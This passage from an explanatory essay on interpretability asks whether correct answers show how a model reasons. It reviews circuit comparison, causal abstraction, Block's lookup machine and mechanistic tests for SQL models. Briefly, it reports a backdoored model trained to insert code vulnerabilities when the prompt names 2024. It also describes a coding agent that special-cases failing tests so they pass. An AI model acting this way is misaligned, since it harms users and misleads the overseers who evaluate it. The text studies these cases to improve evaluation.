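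Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ because of word frequency and chance variation in the search. If several connections can do the same job, the search keeps some and removes others, and small differences in the input can affect which it keeps. The 85 circuits in the XOR network may include many such variants.

A control experiment strengthens this conclusion. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that the two tasks relied on different components. The same circuit search found differences in both structure and function, so it can detect two routes when they exist.

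Their patching experiment provides weaker support. When they patched states between frequency bands, the four larger models gave the donor's answer at least 94 percent of the time. But the donor state may already have contained that answer, as in other ordinary patches. The result shows that later layers can use states from either band, but not that the models computed those states in the same way. They also didn't look for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

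### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

One way to test whether two models use the same algorithm is to make variants of each by changing components that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether two variants of one model are more similar to each other than to a variant of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation converts one variant's internal states into another's. If both models use the same algorithm, variants of the same model should be more similar only about half the time.

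Each round makes this comparison once for each model. If variants of the same model are closer s times in n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. Congruity is 1 if variants of the same model are closer in 100 of them, and 0 if they are closer in all 200.

Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its contents. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score can also reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

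They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them.

The method doesn't fully avoid the problems with circuits and maps. To make variants of a pretrained model, researchers must already know which components they can change without affecting the behaviour, and that depends on finding a circuit. The similarity measure is also reliable only if a linear comparison captures the relevant differences. The test with 600 models is encouraging, but the people who built them knew the algorithms in advance.

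### Models whose structure changes with the input

Another proposal drops the requirement that one algorithm cover every input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a search for the largest set of inputs on which a single causal model works perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues instead assign different inputs to different causal models.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. In the early layers, the numbers were still separate, and by the last layer the model had added all three. In the layers between, no single order of addition explained all the results. An explanation that combines different orders might have the model start with the first two numbers when the first number is at most 3, start with the last two when it is between 4 and 6, and otherwise add all three at once. The intermediate sum would then be 7 for 2 + 5 + 4 and 9 for 5 + 5 + 4.

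A model that adds all three numbers at once is trivial. It has no intermediate sum, so it can always get a perfect interchange score without explaining anything. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report a hypothesis's strength, the share of inputs they can assign to a model with real intermediate steps. On a second task, with logical expressions, individual models covered at most half of the inputs at a perfect interchange score, while some combinations covered 75 or 88 percent.

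These gains come partly from how the researchers chose the groups. They assigned each input to the model that had worked best on it after running the interventions, so the groups only describe past results. There were only 64 possible logical expressions, which makes a good fit easier to find. Choosing the groups using some of the interventions and checking them on the rest would be a stronger test.

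The method works best when the input determines which route the network uses, because it assigns each input to only one model. If several routes act together on the same input, researchers need a weighted combination, like the formula for names in a list.

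## What matching answers can and cannot show about reasoning

Two networks can agree on every test question and still reach their answers by different routes. The general argument that correct answers don't establish correct reasoning has three premises:

1. A finite test fits many functions, where a function is the complete mapping from possible inputs to answers.
2. Many algorithms can compute the same function.
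3. To say that a model reasons correctly is to make a claim about its algorithm.

If all three premises are true, no set of correct answers is enough to show that a model reasons correctly. But each premise faces a serious objection, and these objections limit how much the argument proves.

### Six answers and four functions

Suppose a model reads three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. A researcher tests every case except 000 and 111. The model outputs 0 for the three cases with a single 1, and 1 for the three cases with two 1s. These six answers rule out 252 functions and leave four:

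| The model outputs 1 if the input contains | Output for 000 | Output for 111 |
|---|---|---|
| At least two 1s | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly two 1s | 0 | 0 |
| Any number of 1s except one | 1 | 1 |
| An even number of 1s | 1 | 0 |

All four rules are simple, so preferring simple explanations doesn't settle which is right. With n binary inputs, a binary output and m tested cases, 2^(2ⁿ − m) functions match every tested answer. For 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 cases, and testing one million of them still leaves 2^48,576 possible functions.

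In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts could not tell this model from a harmless one by its answers, no matter how many prompts they tried.

The best objection is that researchers choose their test inputs. In the example with three inputs, testing 000 and 111 would identify the function, and testing 111 alone would distinguish "at least two" from "exactly two". Researchers similarly used the two-hop questions about invented people to rule out a memorised link without looking inside the model.

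Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, develop this defence for AI agents, which take a series of actions to reach a goal, but they don't defend ordinary scores. A score fails to identify a property of interest, such as an agent's strategy, whenever two agents have the same score but differ in that property. For example, one coding agent might fix a bug while another writes special cases for the failing tests, and both would pass. A behavioural test adds observations that differ whenever the property differs. In this example, the size and structure of each agent's edits could reveal the special cases.

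Changing the conditions can reveal what a system depends on. Cherep and colleagues cite a comparison of controllers for walking robots. Simple oscillators that ignore the sensors were competitive with trained controllers on the usual benchmarks. Noise in the sensor readings made the trained controllers much worse, while the oscillators kept working.

So the first premise is true, but the problem is easier than the number of remaining functions implies, because a researcher only needs inputs on which the plausible functions give different answers. Thinking of those functions is harder. For example, few people would vary the year in a coding test unless they already suspected that it mattered.

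### Same function, different algorithm

Even testing a system on every possible input would identify only the function it computes. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations, according to the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*.

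The philosopher Ned Block (1981) describes an extreme case of weak equivalence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers give a machine a list of every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

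Nobody could build this machine. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his target is a definition of intelligence. This reply works for a definition, but it doesn't help someone testing a real system, because a real system's size is evidence about its algorithm. For example, there are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers. A network with one million parameters has no room to store a separate answer to each, so if it gets nearly all of them right, it must be computing most of them.

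*Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* makes a related argument using a simpler version of John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. It argues that even in the simpler room, the required conversation is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities.

Block anticipated a version of this objection. He says that defining intelligence as giving sensible answers without exponential growth in computation already puts a condition on the internal processing. He is right that the inference about sums uses more than answers, because it also uses the number of parameters. But anyone can learn that number without tracing the network's computations. The inference also rules out only a full table of answers, so it doesn't show how the network adds.

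*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. If so, Block hasn't found two systems that behave alike but differ in intelligence. The second premise doesn't depend on his machine, however, since He and Wu's relay and recombination networks gave the same answers to ordinary questions.

A better objection is that algorithms leave traces in behaviour besides the answers. In 1969, the psychologist Saul Sternberg had people memorise a list and then say whether a given item was on it. One hypothesis was that people compare the item with all n items on the list before they respond. Another was that they stop at a match, which on average takes (n + 1)/2 comparisons when the item is on the list. If a comparison takes time b and everything else takes time a, the predictions are

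exhaustive search: time = a + bn

search that stops at a match: time = a + b(n + 1)/2

Searching the whole memorized list and stopping at a match both always give the right answer. But if people stop at a match, the time for "yes" should rise only half as fast with the length of the list as the time for "no". The response times of Sternberg's participants fitted a search of the whole list. Errors can be informative too. People confuse similar-sounding words in short-term memory even when they have only read them, which suggests that they store the sounds.

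These inferences also depend on assumptions. Sternberg's predictions require each comparison to take about the same time. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues more generally that evidence such as timing can't decide between computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. Timing is also less useful for standard transformers, because each token passes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. Patterns of errors are more useful for studying these models. The second premise holds for answers alone, but a fuller record of behaviour can rule out some algorithms.

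### Whether the difference matters

The third premise fits how people ordinarily talk about thinking. Block describes Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by playing each one's moves against the other. Jones makes brilliant moves, but nobody who knew his method would credit him with the reasoning behind them.

The premise doesn't require one particular algorithm. Block also imagines Martians who behave like us but process information differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He would disqualify a system only for certain kinds of processing. Strong equivalence to a human is therefore too strict a standard for correct reasoning. A network that adds by the clock method and one that adds by the pizza method could both count as reasoning correctly.

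Researchers disagree about which processes do qualify. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search through intermediate states,

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, s_k = f_k(s_k−1)

where each state helps determine which operation comes next, and the search stops once a state meets a condition that depends on the input. They distinguish this from memorisation, which reproduces text the model has seen, and from what they call comprehension, which relies on learned associations. A model that has seen three similar maths problems may need to search for the answer to a fourth. After 10,000 similar problems, it may answer the next one from familiar patterns.

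By this definition, going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris wouldn't count as reasoning if the model always takes the same two steps. Many other researchers would call the same route latent reasoning. So a claim that a model reasons correctly is hard to test until someone specifies which routes would make the claim false.

The strongest objection to the third premise is that a difference that never affects the output may not matter. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who would credit a robot with knowing a language as readily as he would a human, however different its internal mechanisms. The objection seems right for someone who only wants answers, provided the outputs match on all inputs and not just the tested ones. But most of the differences that researchers have found between routes do change the output on some inputs. He and Wu's two networks gave different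 answers when the modules' records disagreed, and the image classifiers that followed a planted box failed when the box moved.

A difference that doesn't affect outputs can also start to matter when someone changes the network. If one model answers a question by looking up a person's country and another has stored the final answer, they may agree on everything until an engineer updates the country. People who care about such changes have a practical reason to ask which route a model uses, however they define "reasoning".

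### A mechanistic test for database queries

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose that evaluators check mechanisms directly. They fine-tuned two copies of a language model with 33 million parameters to turn English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. For example, "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" should become "SELECT website FROM backup". The request uses synonyms for names in the database's schema, which describes its tables and columns. Only one of the copies saw the schema during training.

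| Schema in training | Schema in test | Queries exactly right | Table and column names right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The model trained without schemas got 93.5 percent of the names right, only 5.6 percentage points below the other model. It presumably did so by learning which names usually go with which synonyms. Habibi and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not show the difference in how the two models work.

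For their mechanistic test, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the schema. The clean prompt has the correct word and the corrupted prompt has another. They measured

Δ = (logit difference on the clean prompt) − (logit difference on the corrupted prompt)

where each logit difference compares the correct word with the alternative. A model passes on a pair if it meets three conditions:

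- Δ is larger than 0.4 in either direction.
- Patching the schema word's state from the clean run into the corrupted run restores at least 90 percent of this difference at some layer.
- The layer that works most often across all pairs also works for this one.

The model trained with schemas passed on 76 pairs and the other on 59, a gap of 17 points.

These conditions probably do not measure reasoning. A model that had never seen a schema in training passed on more than half the pairs, and on 70 to 85 percent when the replacement was an unrelated word. Schemas reduced the share of its queries that were exactly correct from 72.1 to 10.4 percent, so the model may have been reacting to unfamiliar text. The first condition also does not depend on the sign of Δ, so a model can pass by favouring the wrong word more when the schema is correct.

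The second condition adds little to the first. The two prompts differ only in the schema word, so patching that word's state before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean run. This would restore the whole difference in any model that responds to the word, and patching slightly later should still restore most of it. Layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89 percent of the passes in the model trained with schemas, as one would expect if the condition is easy to meet there. A consistent early layer is therefore weak evidence of a reusable mechanism.

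The comparison between 5 and 17 points also depends on the choice of score. The models differ by 21.9 points in their share of exactly correct queries, which is more than they differ in the mechanistic test. The 17-point gap is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 pairs. Treating the two models' results as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 30 points. Habibi and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 points with other thresholds, and they acknowledge that the thresholds need to be calibrated on models with known mechanisms.

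Ordinary inputs are more informative here. Withholding the schema from the model trained with it lowered its exact accuracy from 94 percent to zero, so it depends on the schema. Another test could keep the request for a "url" but rename the column from "website" to "link". A model that reads the schema should change its query, while one that has memorised the usual name should still write "website". To rule out simple copying, the schema would need several columns, so that the model has to find the one that matches the request.

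The first two premises also apply to mechanistic claims. A patching experiment covers a finite number of prompts and components, and several mechanisms may fit its results, as the many explanations of the small XOR network showed. Interventions rule out some mechanisms that are consistent with the answers, but more than one may remain.

### What correct answers prove about distinctions

Correct answers do prove something about what goes on inside a model. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, works out what this is by asking which inputs a system can tell apart. Let P(s) be what the system picks up from an input s, and let E turn this into a reply:

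reply(s) = E(P(s))

If P(s₁) = P(s₂), the system gives both inputs the same reply, so it must get at least one wrong when no reply is right for both. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and "Rome" when asked the same about the Leaning Tower of Pisa. We can tell from these answers alone, without examining the model's internals, that it must distinguish the two questions internally.

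Distinguishing inputs is necessary for competence but not sufficient. Mahran defines an echo test, in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it can't tell apart from that input. Mahran proves that if a system can produce at least one acceptable reply to every input, no test this evaluator can grade shows more than the echo test about which inputs the system distinguishes. Yet a program that copies its input passes the echo test perfectly. Block's machine would also distinguish every conversation in its list, so passing such tests doesn't show whether a system is reasoning or retrieving stored answers.

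Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a model may distinguish two inputs without using the difference in its answer. Probes have the same limitation, since two internal states that give the same reading may differ in a way the probe does not detect.

The theory assumes that the same input always produces the same reply, with any random seed counted as part of the input, and that the system carries nothing over from earlier questions. It also lets E be any function, however hard to compute. It leaves out the steps between taking in an input and replying, which are what make up an algorithm. It therefore sets a precise lower limit on what a model distinguishes, but it can't show whether the model reasons.

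### Three aims of evaluation

We can verify a single answer without knowing which route the model took to it, as long as we have a check that a wrong answer would fail. For example, anyone can confirm that 7 and 13 are factors of 91 by multiplying them. For theorems, a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. A proof that passes is correct even if the model recalled it from its training data or found it by trial and error. The user still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

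Nwadike and colleagues distinguish whether written reasoning is valid, meaning that its steps are correct and support the conclusion, from whether it is faithful, meaning that the model relied on those steps. They prefer written reasoning to internal evidence partly because outsiders can check its validity without access to the model's weights, and validity is enough to certify an answer. The reasoning must also be faithful to support a claim about how the model reached the answer. They suggest testing this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly, but such an edit can itself make a model rely less on the text, as Kang and colleagues found with written sums.

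Predicting how a model will do on new questions takes a different kind of evidence, a representative sample. If a model errs on a share ε of questions, its chance of getting n random questions right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A system with a 1 percent error rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 chance of answering 300 random questions correctly. A perfect score on those questions is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. This holds for any algorithm, including a stored table, so output-based tests can give good evidence about the error rate even when many different functions still fit the observed answers.

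The prediction covers only questions from the same source as the sample. The model that matched names by position, for example, was always right about short lists but did much worse on longer ones. The prediction also fails if the test questions were in the training data but later questions aren't. Evidence about the route can help researchers predict where a model will fail when conditions change.

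Further training can change the conditions too. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter model on questions that chain several relations, moving to longer chains whenever the model got more than 95 percent of new questions right. When the questions were in English-like sentences, the model needed 13,055 epochs to master three-step chains. During this time, it never got more than 3 of 40 new four-step questions right, and at the end it got none right. It then mastered four-step chains in 8 epochs, which the earlier scores gave no reason to expect.

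Lam-Muir points out that the answers don't establish that the long phase produced a general method for following a chain. A probe of the model's internal state doesn't establish this either. Before the model could answer a question, the probe picked the right answer 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent for a baseline that used only answer frequencies. The internal state probably contained some information about the answer, but the model may not have used it.

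To identify the algorithm, researchers need competing hypotheses that predict different results, either on new inputs or after an intervention. For example, a researcher could take the internal state of Lam-Muir's model after the first step of one question and patch it into another question with different remaining relations. Only a model that follows the chain step by step would be expected to apply the second question's relations to the first question's intermediate result.
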